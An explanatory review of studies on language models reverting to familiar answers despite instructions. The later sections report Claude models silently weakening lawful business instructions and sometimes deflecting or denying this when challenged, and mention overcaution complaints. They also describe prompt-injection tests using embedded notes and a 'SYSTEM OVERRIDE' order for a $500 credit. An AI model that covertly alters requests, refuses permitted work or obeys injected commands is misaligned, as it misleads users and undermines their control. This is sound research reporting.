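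However, the filter may have removed too much. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause about how much weight the same bags held the previous season, although most people would see that it didn't matter. It kept a similar clause about unpaid days off in an earlier month. A language model may tend to label a clause ambiguous when it misleads language models, in which case the filter would remove genuine failures along with unfair questions. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the items instead of 12%, and the drop still vanished. But the two judges often disagreed, and both were language models. The testers could filter better by having people solve the problems and keeping only the clauses that those people ignore.

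The test is largely solved for unambiguous clauses of this kind. It also covered only primary-school arithmetic, which the strongest models can do reliably.

The same objection applies to other altered problems to different degrees. "How is this possible?" is a strange question about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, and a reader may well assume there is a catch. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick in text that looks like a riddle could be rational, but reply that the models still failed to check whether the content required one. Their reply is strongest for items on which the trick answer contradicts the text. For example, a piano is the answer to the riddle about something that has keys but can't open locks, but it is wrong under any interpretation when the riddle is changed to say that the thing can open locks.

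One *BrainBench* question asks whether someone whose boat needs repair should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The official answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there. A cautious person might reply that a damaged boat should not sail anywhere. All eight models got the same three of the 100 questions wrong on every attempt. Without a human comparison, it is unclear whether the models share a blind spot or the official answers are open to dispute.

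The objection is weaker for the paired medical cases. Doctors approved nearly all the pairs they reviewed, and a model could not reasonably take a patient's symptoms to mean something else, as it might with a figure of speech. Without the added diagnostic system, no model in that study solved more than 16% of the pairs, partly because most models also failed on the control cases.

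## Whether longer reasoning helps a model leave the familiar answer

Many of the failures on altered problems came from models that answered almost immediately. For the altered riddles, Fascendini and colleagues left the models' thinking modes off and asked them for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. A long chain of thought before the answer could help or hurt.

Longer reasoning could help by giving the model time to detect the changed detail. But a familiar solution has many steps, and each step the model writes makes the next one more probable, so longer reasoning could also hurt. In the chess experiments, further search led some experts to the better move and kept others on the familiar one.

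Some comparisons mix the effect of reasoning for longer with that of being trained to reason. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, was trained differently from its non-reasoning counterpart V3 and also writes much more. Switching one model's thinking mode on and off comes closer to changing only how long it reasons.

### ReasoningTrap

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, introduced ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. They started from 220 difficult problems in two standard collections, AIME and MATH500. One OpenAI model proposed five changes to each problem, and another discarded those that made the problem contradictory or unsolvable or left its solution the same. A person with mathematical expertise checked the rest.

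The researchers removed the difficulty from the puzzles. One puzzle asks how to measure 3 gallons of water with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug. The 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas, so they provide less independent evidence than 80 unrelated puzzles would.

The main measure is accuracy among replies that showed some understanding of the conditions. A language model judged this by checking whether any part of a reply's first 15 paragraphs resembled a step in the correct solution. The table gives the results in per cent.

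| Model | Altered AIME, thinking off | Thinking on | Altered MATH500, thinking off | Thinking on | Altered puzzles, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 33 | 51 | 35 | 74 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46 | 24 | 55 | 27 | 74 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 50 | 57 | 56 | 70 | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 57 | 42 | 40 | 80 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V3 (off) and R1 (on) | 55 | 49 | 61 | 49 | 66 | 52 |

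Every score was lower with thinking, but the drop was much larger for the Qwen models than for Gemini, whose results barely changed on two of the three sets. With thinking on, the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on both mathematics sets and no better on the puzzles.

The measure can exaggerate the drop, because it leaves out different replies for each model. By this measure, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 39% on the puzzles and its paired model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 41%. When all replies are counted, QwQ was ahead by 38% to 30%. The choice of measure hardly matters for Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy across all puzzle replies still fell from 68% to 37% with thinking on.

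### How the reasoning went wrong

Jang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In "interpretation overload", the model switches between several readings of a plain condition. In "input distrust", it treats the prompt as if it contained a typo or a bad translation. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the conditions, often the last or most noticeable ones.

One puzzle begins with a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to a famous problem about breeding rabbits. Another prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

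The Tower of Hanoi case comes close to entrenchment. The model had clearly processed the instruction, because its output gave a reason for ignoring it. The instruction also made it hard to argue, as one can for many altered puzzles, that a sensible reader would assume the familiar version.

The researchers compared each paragraph of a reply with the original solution and the correct new one to see when models fall back on a familiar solution. Accuracy held steady until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. When reasoning models got a problem wrong, the later parts of their replies were closer to the original solution than the earlier parts were. Ordinary models showed no consistent pattern.

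The mathematics results deserve less weight, because three of the six sample problems in the paper are faulty. One asks for every $x$ that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2$$

and its official answer includes $x=-1$, which makes the denominator zero. A second gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can be as small as 1/84. A third asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value. A model that reasons carefully is more likely to notice such faults and to lose marks for being right. It may also have good reason to suspect an error in the prompt. The puzzles have fewer problems of this kind, so the drop on them is better evidence.

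Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, added a control that ReasoningTrap lacks. They simplified 97 famous puzzles and rewrote 64 of the simplified versions in a new setting. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers, they can never all become the same colour. The simplified version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon. The rewritten version replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams.

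Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the simplified ones, although both needed the same logic. The models therefore had some of the necessary ability but failed to use it when the wording was familiar. The study included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes reused steps from the harder original puzzles. Reasoning training had not eliminated the problem, but the comparison does not show whether it reduced or worsened it.

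### Changing only the length

Jang and colleagues also tested length directly, keeping the parameters and thinking mode the same. They let Qwen3-32B think until it reached a limit, then inserted a sentence saying that time was short and it had to answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on the altered and original problems, using the same measure as before.

| Limit on thinking | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
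|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2,000 tokens) | 54 | 31 | 51 | 69 |
| Medium (6,000 for AIME, 4,000 for MATH500) | 44 | 52 | 44 | 80 |
| High (10,000 for AIME, 6,000 for MATH500) | 40 | 58 | 41 | 83 |
| No added limit | 33 | 75 | 35 | 88 |

More thinking steadily improved results on the original problems and worsened them on the altered ones. At the lowest thinking limit, the model did at least as well on altered problems as it did with thinking off (54% against 45% on AIME, and 51% either way on MATH500). So thinking hurt this model's results on altered problems only when it ran long. The faulty official answers may account for part of the trend.

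OpenAI's o4-mini showed the opposite trend, with accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rising from 39% at low reasoning effort to 52% at medium and 53% at high. The two results may not conflict, because the researchers interrupted Qwen mid-reasoning but used o4-mini's built-in effort setting. Still, they show that longer reasoning does not always make models more rigid.

The effect of training is harder to isolate. On the altered AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63%. Other teams had trained it further with different kinds of reward, and the five resulting models scored between 47% and 59%. Because all five started from the same parameters, the later training probably contributed to their lower scores. But that training can also change how much a model writes, and the researchers did not hold length constant.

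A model may still write out some reasoning with thinking turned off. Jang and colleagues told every model to reason step by step, including those with thinking off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that the off switch works less well on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones, and that an ordinary request to go step by step can bring back visible reasoning even with the switch off. Studies that compare the two settings may therefore be comparing long reasoning with short reasoning.

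### More reasoning on the strong-prior tasks

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tested longer reasoning on tasks where larger models had done worse in the 2022 contest. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers combined a token budget with prompts ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and turned thinking off for the lowest setting. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning can't be turned off, they used the low, medium and high effort settings. They plotted accuracy against the number of tokens each model actually used, because a bigger budget produced only somewhat longer reasoning.

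All three models improved with more reasoning on Resisting Correction, where the model has to copy a sentence with its mistake intact. The other two strong-prior tasks gave mixed results:

- On Memo Trap, which asks for an unusual ending to a familiar saying, o3 and o4-mini improved. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once it began to think, but did not get any worse as it thought for longer.
- On Redefine, which gives symbols such as π a new value, Claude Sonnet 4 improved, while o3 and o4-mini stayed about the same.

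Longer reasoning therefore did not reproduce the decline the contest found with larger models. These tasks are also much simpler than ReasoningTrap's mathematics. The prompt states the unusual requirement and the model only has to carry it out, so a chain of thought that repeats the requirement may be enough for the model to follow it.

For other tasks, the same researchers let each model choose its own length, sampled five replies to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. This is closer to normal use but gives weaker evidence about the effect of length, since a model may write more because it is already having trouble. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often have longer chains of thought than right ones.

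Reasoning can also look more helpful than it is when the model chooses how long to reason. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' values bias their numerical estimates. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer. But most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on what the researchers call the "bad" side of a threshold, and those first estimates also led to less bias. The extra reasoning therefore may not have reduced the bias.

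### Special rules in chess and card games

In the tests described so far, the model was told what had changed. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead had models work out unusual rules from records of play. The games were variants of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice and blackjack, each with some normal rules and some special ones. For example, a special chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The model saw 10 to 12 moves and had to describe how each piece moved.

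Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The gaps were similar in the other games.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of training or of reasoning length, because each pair consisted of two different models. The reasoning version of DeepSeek, for example, had 32 billion parameters, while V3 had 671 billion. The results also do not measure obedience, because nobody had told the models to set the normal rules aside. A model could fail because it had not worked out what had changed, as with the flipped labels in film reviews.

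In three reasoning models, the most common error was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits, which accounted for 40% to 61% of the failures in each game. The models also invented rules and generalised from too few examples. These errors do not look much like a return to ordinary chess or poker. Heavy practice on mathematics could have made arithmetic a habit, but the study did not test that.

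Jin and colleagues offer a simple model of how reasoning can compound a mistake. Let $e_k$ be the gap between the model's belief after step $k$ and the right answer. Then

$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ measures how well the step is aimed at the problem, from −1 to 1, $\gamma_k$ is the weight the model gives it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error. Ignoring the random part, a step with weight 0.5 and aim 0.8 shrinks the gap to 0.6 of its former size. A step with the same weight and an aim of −0.8 widens it to 1.4 times its former size. A step borrowed from the wrong familiar solution would be of the second kind.

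They conclude that more reasoning reduces the error up to a best length and increases it after that. The equation alone does not guarantee this. If all steps have the same weight and are equally good on average, the expected squared error after each step is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed amount, so it either keeps falling or keeps rising. A turning point requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones. ReasoningTrap provides some evidence of that, since the wrong replies became more like the familiar solution as they went on.

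To organise the models' reasoning better, the researchers gave them a template for breaking down the task, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%. The reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones in most games.

### Reasoning about explicit instructions

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow instructions that a user might add to an ordinary request, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They ran the same models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, so their training was the same in both conditions. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, 13 of 14 models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only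 from 90.6% to 90.2%. On a second test with more complicated instructions, every model did worse when it reasoned.

The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V3, which scored 85.2% on IFEval, with R1, which scored 83.3%. They acknowledge that this comparison is not fully controlled, because R1 may have had training beyond learning to reason.

Most of these instructions do not contradict a strong habit, so the overall scores are weak evidence about familiar patterns. The researchers' reading of more than 1,500 samples is more useful. Reasoning often helped models follow wording rules that went against their defaults, such as leaving out the final punctuation mark or using the letter "q" six times. It often hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful comment after being told to give only a quotation. In the quotation case, the chain of thought gave the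 model more opportunity to break the rule by following its habit of explaining things.

Li and colleagues also measured the models' attention to the words of the instruction while writing the answer, and found that it was lower after a chain of thought. This is consistent with the instruction losing influence as more text follows it, but does not prove that lower attention caused the failures.

### Newer models

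Results from 2026 on other kinds of bias give little reason to expect that more thinking alone will help a model leave the familiar answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, each with and without a detail that should not affect the choice. Kraishan tested two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, with thinking off and on, which kept each model's parameters the same. Thinking did not reliably make either model less sensitive to the irrelevant detail.

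Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens the models actually used. When the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude's average use rose only from 437 to 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit on 79% of its calls. Because GPT-5.1 did not reason more at higher limits, its results can't show whether more reasoning makes a difference. Overall, the results provide little evidence about very long reasoning.

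*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) made a similar comparison with three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. All four failed to distinguish misleading numbers in a source from plausible ones, whether thinking was on or off. The weakness was present before the chain of thought began and was not corrected by it.

The content of a model's chain of thought may matter more than its length. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied decisions in which models can prioritise protecting a particular subject over comparing the physical consequences. Inserting reasoning that favoured protection made models more likely to prioritise it. Raising the thinking effort made several models less likely to do so, but there was no steady trend across all of them.

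Short instructions about what to attend to have helped somewhat. Kraishan tested anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, though with so few questions the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). In ReasoningTrap, Jang and colleagues tried three hints against the failures they had identified, such as telling the model that the problem contained no typos. The best hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 33% to 45% on altered AIME problems and from 35% to 47% on altered MATH500 problems, without lowering it on the originals. Even with the hints, the model often went back to the familiar solution.

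## Instructions to depart from the usual way of answering

Proverbs, riddles and the rules of chess are familiar to language models because people have written about them often. Other patterns come from post-training, in which developers reward a particular way of answering. Chatbots tend to correct mistakes, put comments in code, give advice as a list, add warnings and answer at some length. Users sometimes tell them not to do these things.

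### How post-training creates habits

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to do by default what most of the example replies do. If nearly all the code in those replies has comments, the model learns to write comments even when no one asks for them. Preference tuning can have a similar effect if people usually prefer replies with a warning or a fuller explanation.

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report from their experience of preparing fine-tuning data that the people who write the examples follow an idealised format of correct, readable answers to error-free questions. They argue that this produces "cognitive inertia", in which models struggle with instructions that break the usual conventions.

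Post-training can therefore raise both terms in the earlier formula for log-odds, $I - F$. It strengthens the pull of instructions, $I$, because it rewards models for following them, and the pull of the usual way of answering, $F$, because the replies it rewards are so similar. A model could get better at following instructions in general and still be less likely to follow an instruction to avoid bullet points. Something like this may have happened in the 2022 contest, where the tendency to correct a sentence that was supposed to be copied grew faster with model size in the series trained on human ratings.

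### Eight kinds of unusual instruction

To test for such habits, Zhang and colleagues listed common conventions in fine-tuning data and reversed them. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and people reviewed the results. The finished test has 1,012 questions on 23 subjects, half in English and half the same questions in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues' first version of *Inverse IFEval* (2025) gives an example of each of the eight types:

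- **Flawed questions.** Two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question asks for their total after 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The model should point out the problem.
- **Deliberate errors.** The model has to explain traffic lights in three sentences, with one typing error in the first, two in the second and three in the third.
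- **Code without comments.** The user wants a command that exports a database, with no comments.
- **Unusual formatting.** The user wants ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without a list or separate paragraphs.
- **Wrong answers on purpose.** The model has to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.
- **Familiar problems with an easier question.** Abby and Bob run at different speeds to the end of a 400-metre path. The model has to say how far each of them ran, which is simply 400 metres.
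- **Instructions that change midway.** The user asks several questions about gemstones, withdraws them all, and finally asks how many sides a triangle has.
- **False passages.** A text says that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model has to answer from the text without correcting it.

Two of these types contain no instruction against a habit. The running problem is an altered textbook exercise, like the riddles without a trick. The flawed questions come closer to testing whether a model is too obedient, since a multiple-choice question normally requires picking one of the options. In one such problem, Claude 4 Opus calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value".

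Language models graded the replies. An initial judge matched scores verified by human experts 88% of the time. The researchers raised this to 98% by picking the best judge for each type of question and improving the grading prompts. The 98% may be slightly too high if they used the same replies to choose the judges and to measure their accuracy.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest in both languages, with 76% in English and 77% in Chinese. GPT-5 and the smaller o3-mini were within two points of it. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers without thinking scored lowest in both, with 30% in English and 31% in Chinese. The table gives the English scores of o3 and four Qwen3 models, in per cent.

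| Type | Qwen3-30B, no thinking | Qwen3-30B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, no thinking | Qwen3-235B, thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions | 27 | 11 | 35 | 6 | 57 |
| Deliberate errors | 14 | 47 | 36 | 57 | 88 |
| Code without comments | 76 | 76 | 85 | 80 | 83 |
| Unusual formatting | 16 | 31 | 22 | 58 | 68 |
| Wrong answers on purpose | 14 | 57 | 22 | 58 | 79 |
| Familiar problems, easier question | 38 | 48 | 47 | 40 | 71 |
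| Instructions that change midway | 40 | 60 | 59 | 65 | 85 |
| False passages | 46 | 72 | 52 | 69 | 82 |
| Overall | 30 | 49 | 40 | 54 | 76 |

Both size and reasoning helped overall, and reasoning helped more. Across the six of eight types that include an instruction against a habit, weighted equally, the larger Qwen3 model scored 46% and the smaller 34% without thinking. With thinking, they scored 64% and 57%, gains of 18 and 23 points. The thinking and non-thinking versions may also differ in training, which could account for some of the gain.

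Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan how to meet an odd requirement and check its draft against it. The results by task type fit this explanation. Thinking raised scores the most on tasks that take planning, such as getting exactly five of ten questions right. Non-thinking models already did well at leaving out comments, which takes no planning.

On the flawed questions, however, thinking lowered the larger model's score from 35% to 6%. Claude's answer about the cup suggests a possible explanation. A model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice that no option is right, but also more chance to find a reason to choose one anyway.

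### Habit or difficulty

The test has no matched standard versions, so it gives no fallback rate, and it counts different kinds of failure together. The Chinese model Doubao 1.6, told to get only one of five easy questions right, answered all five correctly, which is a clear return to habit. But Claude 4 Opus, told to put three typing errors in a sentence, put in four ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"), so it departed from correct spelling without trouble but miscounted.

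In another case, the user told GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to "strictly avoid using bullet point format". The model wrote a numbered list, and the grader marked this as a failure. The user probably didn't want a numbered list either, though a literal reader could argue that numbers aren't bullet points.

Zhang and colleagues let five models try each question 32 times and counted only the best reply. Four of the models scored close to 90% or higher. They could do most of what the test asked at least some of the time, so inability is unlikely to explain many of the failures. With 32 attempts, though, a model could also get a fiddly requirement right by luck.

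Scores on ordinary instructions poorly predicted how well models followed instructions to depart from their usual way of answering. The non-thinking Qwen3-235B came fifth among 15 models on IFEval, which tests checkable rules such as word limits, but near the bottom on *Inverse IFEval*. GPT-OSS-120B's results were even more uneven. In English, it scored 72% on unusual formatting, just behind GPT-5, but only 33% on giving wrong answers on purpose, where o3-mini scored 94%. A general ability to override habits would not produce such a gap. The model's developer may have put more training into giving correct answers than into formatting them neatly.

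That explanation is a guess, and so is the broader claim that fine-tuning data causes the failures. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after fine-tuning or examine the tested models' training data. Some of the habits, such as spelling words correctly, are also common in pretraining text.

The models in this study date from 2025, but newer ones also return to their usual behavior. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of AI agents from November, took tasks that a reference model could already do and added instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent completed the task correctly but broke one of the added instructions. Agents most often broke rules about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which steps to follow. That share is weak evidence about ordinary use, because for some tasks people kept adding instructions until the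 reference model failed.

### Choosing the wrong answer on request

Farajidizaji and Raina provide the cleaner comparison by size, because their five Qwen3.5 models share a design and post-training method and every item has a standard version. On their reading test, the largest model almost always followed the instruction to choose a wrong option. The table gives fallback rates for four of their other eight question sets, as percentages averaged over three phrasings. The rates count only items that a model answered correctly when asked normally.

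| Task | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, choose a wrong option | 80 | 92 | 36 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Film reviews, report the opposite sentiment | 94 | 84 | 37 | 50 | 9 |
| Financial news, report the opposite sentiment | 98 | 94 | 33 | 57 | 2 |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith), return twice the answer | 61 | 22 | 20 | 5 | 18 |

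On questions with fixed options, the two smallest models mostly answered as usual despite the changed instruction, while the largest followed it almost every time. The largest model's only clear setback was on MultiArith, where its failure rate was 18%, compared with 5% for the next-largest model. On two larger sets of arithmetic problems, failure rates were low for both the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models.

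The results in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. Picking options at random would score 25% on the science questions, which have four options, and 50% on the film reviews, which have two. The model with 9 billion parameters scored fairly close to both figures. It could do the tasks, so it wasn't guessing in the ordinary sense, but whether it followed the instruction depended heavily on how the instruction was phrased.

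A low fallback rate also doesn't rule out other mistakes, which matters most for the small models because they were bad at arithmetic. The smallest solved only about 16 of the 180 MultiArith problems to begin with, so its 61% is based on very few cases.

Farajidizaji and Raina turned thinking off and, for questions with fixed options, compared the probabilities of the possible answers at the first word. The largest model overrode the habit without writing anything first. Surprisingly, the non-thinking Qwen3-235B, a much bigger model from the previous generation, scored only 22% on giving wrong answers on purpose in *Inverse IFEval*. The newer model may have had better post-training. The tasks also differ, since picking any wrong option is much easier than answering a whole set of questions with exactly the required number of mistakes.

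### Telling large models to be brief

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found that large models can drop the habit of answering at length when told to. On the 115 problems where small models had done better than large ones, the researcher asked three small and four large models to answer mathematical problems in under 50 words and reading questions in under 10. The small models' scores fell by only 3 points on average under this limit.

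With the word limit, the ranking reversed on two of the five sets of problems. Small models had led by 13 points on primary-school mathematics and 27 points on university science and mathematics, but under the limit the large models led by 8 and 16 points. The small models' lead on the yes-or-no reading questions stayed at about 24 points. Those questions require combining several sentences, so the extra words may have been useful there.

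The two reversals come from 13 and 11 problems, which the researcher had selected because small models did better on them. Selecting problems this way exaggerates the small models' original lead, so part of any later recovery could be chance. The drop in length is more reliable, and it means these models followed an instruction that went against their usual way of answering.

The larger models wrote 59% more than the small ones on these problems, but they still shortened their answers when the user asked. A habit can therefore be stronger in larger models without being harder to change with instructions. The study did not check whether the long answers came from pretraining or post-training.

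### When a model obeys the wrong text

Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, which can cause problems when an instruction appears in the text a model is working on rather than in the user's request. *The Curse of Helpfulness* tested this with a benchmark called DistractionIF. The user asks the model to translate or polish a text, for example. The text contains three leftovers that look like instructions, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or the words "Output as JSON". The model should treat these as part of the text.

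GPT-4o graded each reply, which passed only if the model did the main job, resisted all three leftovers and used the right format. With thinking off, the average pass rate among Qwen3 models fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion. The smallest model's score is surprising because passing required doing the main job as well as resisting the leftovers.

The researchers think larger models over-interpret the text. When part of a pasted document looks like a request, a large model tries to fulfill it, while a small model treats the whole document as one block.

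To look for signs of this in the probabilities, they used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $x_i$. They divided the perplexity of distracted replies by that of correct ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model finds both equally natural. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.30 for the one with 32 billion parameters, so every model preferred the correct replies but the larger one did so by less.

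Part of that decline may have a simpler explanation. All the distracted replies came from Qwen3-235B, and the correct ones from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like Qwen3-235B, the largest in the family, so they may assign its replies higher probability whatever those replies contain. This problem doesn't affect the falling pass rates.

Thinking made the dense Qwen3 models, with up to about 32 billion parameters, more distractible. Dense models use all their parameters for every word. Thinking helped three Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. One of those had 30 billion parameters in total, so size alone can't explain why thinking helped some models and hurt others.

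Training changed the behaviour more predictably. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for each of the five points it met. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the instruction and text came in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the instruction came in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sets. Its score on IFEval did not fall, so learning to ignore stray requests did not make it worse at following real ones.

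### Is obedience itself entrenched?

A model that turns a translation into JSON because of a stray note in the text is following a habit from post-training. But this counts as entrenchment only if an instruction rules the habit out. DistractionIF marks the text as material to work on and doesn't tell the model to disregard notes inside it. A human assistant who found "Output as JSON" in a document might also wonder whether the boss wanted it.

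The contest's Prompt Injection task fits the definition better. Models were instructed to copy sentences and ignore any commands in them, and beyond a certain size, larger models did this worse. Adding a similar instruction to the DistractionIF prompts would show whether newer models still obey embedded commands when the user has told them not to.

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) gave customer-service agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, a ticket that asked about a change fee but also contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" and an order to issue a $500 travel credit. None of the agents issued the credit in 144 attempts, including 24 in which they had no rule against such orders. Most answered the question about the fee. However, this was a single, obvious trick that developers have good reason to train against, and a polite editorial note is much harder to recognise as something to ignore.

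### Silent changes to business documents

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) reported a different kind of disobedience in some of the newest models. The study tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy or updating a company's internal software. A model could write what the user had asked for, or suggest changes separately. AlShikh counted how often models instead weakened or altered the request without saying so.

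Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, reached 13.8%. The Claude figures count some runs without a usable result as compliant. Excluding those runs raises the rates to 46.3% and 35.8%.

The gap was widest in four areas, whose rates are shown here in per cent. The last two rows give the rates for all 12 areas and for the remaining eight, the latter calculated from the other rows.

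| Area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8 | 19.9 |
| Personnel | 66.7 | 5.1 |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4 | 6.5 |
| All 12 areas | 36.2 | 5.8 |
| The other eight areas | about 20 | about 4 |

AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells AI models and tools to businesses and so competes with the developers of some of the models in the study. This isn't grounds for dismissing the result, but it is a reason to want an independent repetition. The grading would need particular care, because it is hard to distinguish an altered instruction from an ordinary choice of wording in a contract or a personnel policy. Moderate disagreement about that distinction could change the rates a good deal, but it would remove the sixfold gap only if it affected Claude's replies far more than the others'.

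In the week before AlShikh's paper appeared, users had accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. On November 29, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Anthropic attributed some of the complaints to overcaution in the model. In June, the company had removed safeguards that limited the original Fable 5's help with AI research without the user's knowledge. Anthropic's denial came three days before AlShikh's paper, so it does not address its figures.

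### Habit, or the model's own judgement

AlShikh's title implies that the models think they know better. AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 of the changes. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of them, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in another 20.0%.

The admissions are weak evidence about the cause. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that a model will almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even when its choice was good. A model may not have access to the reasons for its earlier output, and an accusation in the prompt makes a confession a likely continuation.

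Breunig's experience suggests a less deliberate cause. During a series of experiments, Claude would respond to an offhand remark by changing many variables in the next run without saying so. Breunig largely solved the problem by giving it written rules, such as freezing variables and changing one thing at a time. GPT and GLM models made similar unannounced changes, as did models with their safety training removed. Breunig thinks developers train models to get on with the work and not ask too many questions, so the models fill gaps with whatever is usual. This explains changes to things the user left open better than it explains the changes AlShikh counted, which were to things the user had specified.

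The distribution across business areas doesn't show whether the silent changes come from judgement or habit. In law, personnel, healthcare and finance, a developer might want a model to be careful about harm to other people, which would suggest judgement. But these areas are also full of standard wording, and a model asked for an unusual payment clause could revert to the usual one out of habit. Even in the other eight areas, where there is perhaps less reason for caution, the two Claude models made silent changes about five times as often as the other models.

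Testing each unusual request in two versions, one harsher than the norm and one more generous, could separate the two explanations. For example, one version might ask for payment within 5 days and the other for payment within 120 days. If the model is following habit, it should drift back towards the standard 30 days in both cases, but if it is acting on a view about fairness, it should soften only the terms it thinks unfair. Camassa and Shiller found this kind of difference in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which followed instructions to depart from a pattern in the prompt far more often when it had no objection to what the instructions made it say.

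Failing to tell the user about a departure from instructions is a separate fault, whatever the reason for the departure. Developers intend models to resist some instructions, but a model can object openly and leave the decision to the user. If it softens a contract clause without saying so, a company may end up with a contract it did not negotiate.

### Capability or training

Capability alone is a poor explanation for the differences between the models. GPT-6.2 Sol, also a new model from a leading developer, made silent changes on 12.4% of the prompts, less than a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also overrode fewer instructions than Opus 5.5, the opposite of what the theory predicts, since Anthropic described the model behind Fable 5.2 as a step forward in general capabilities.

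Capability could still play a smaller part. Without Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol, the rate for the remaining 11 models was 4.5%, so those two were also above the rest. But the highest scorers in any group will differ from the others, and the comparison does not control for training.

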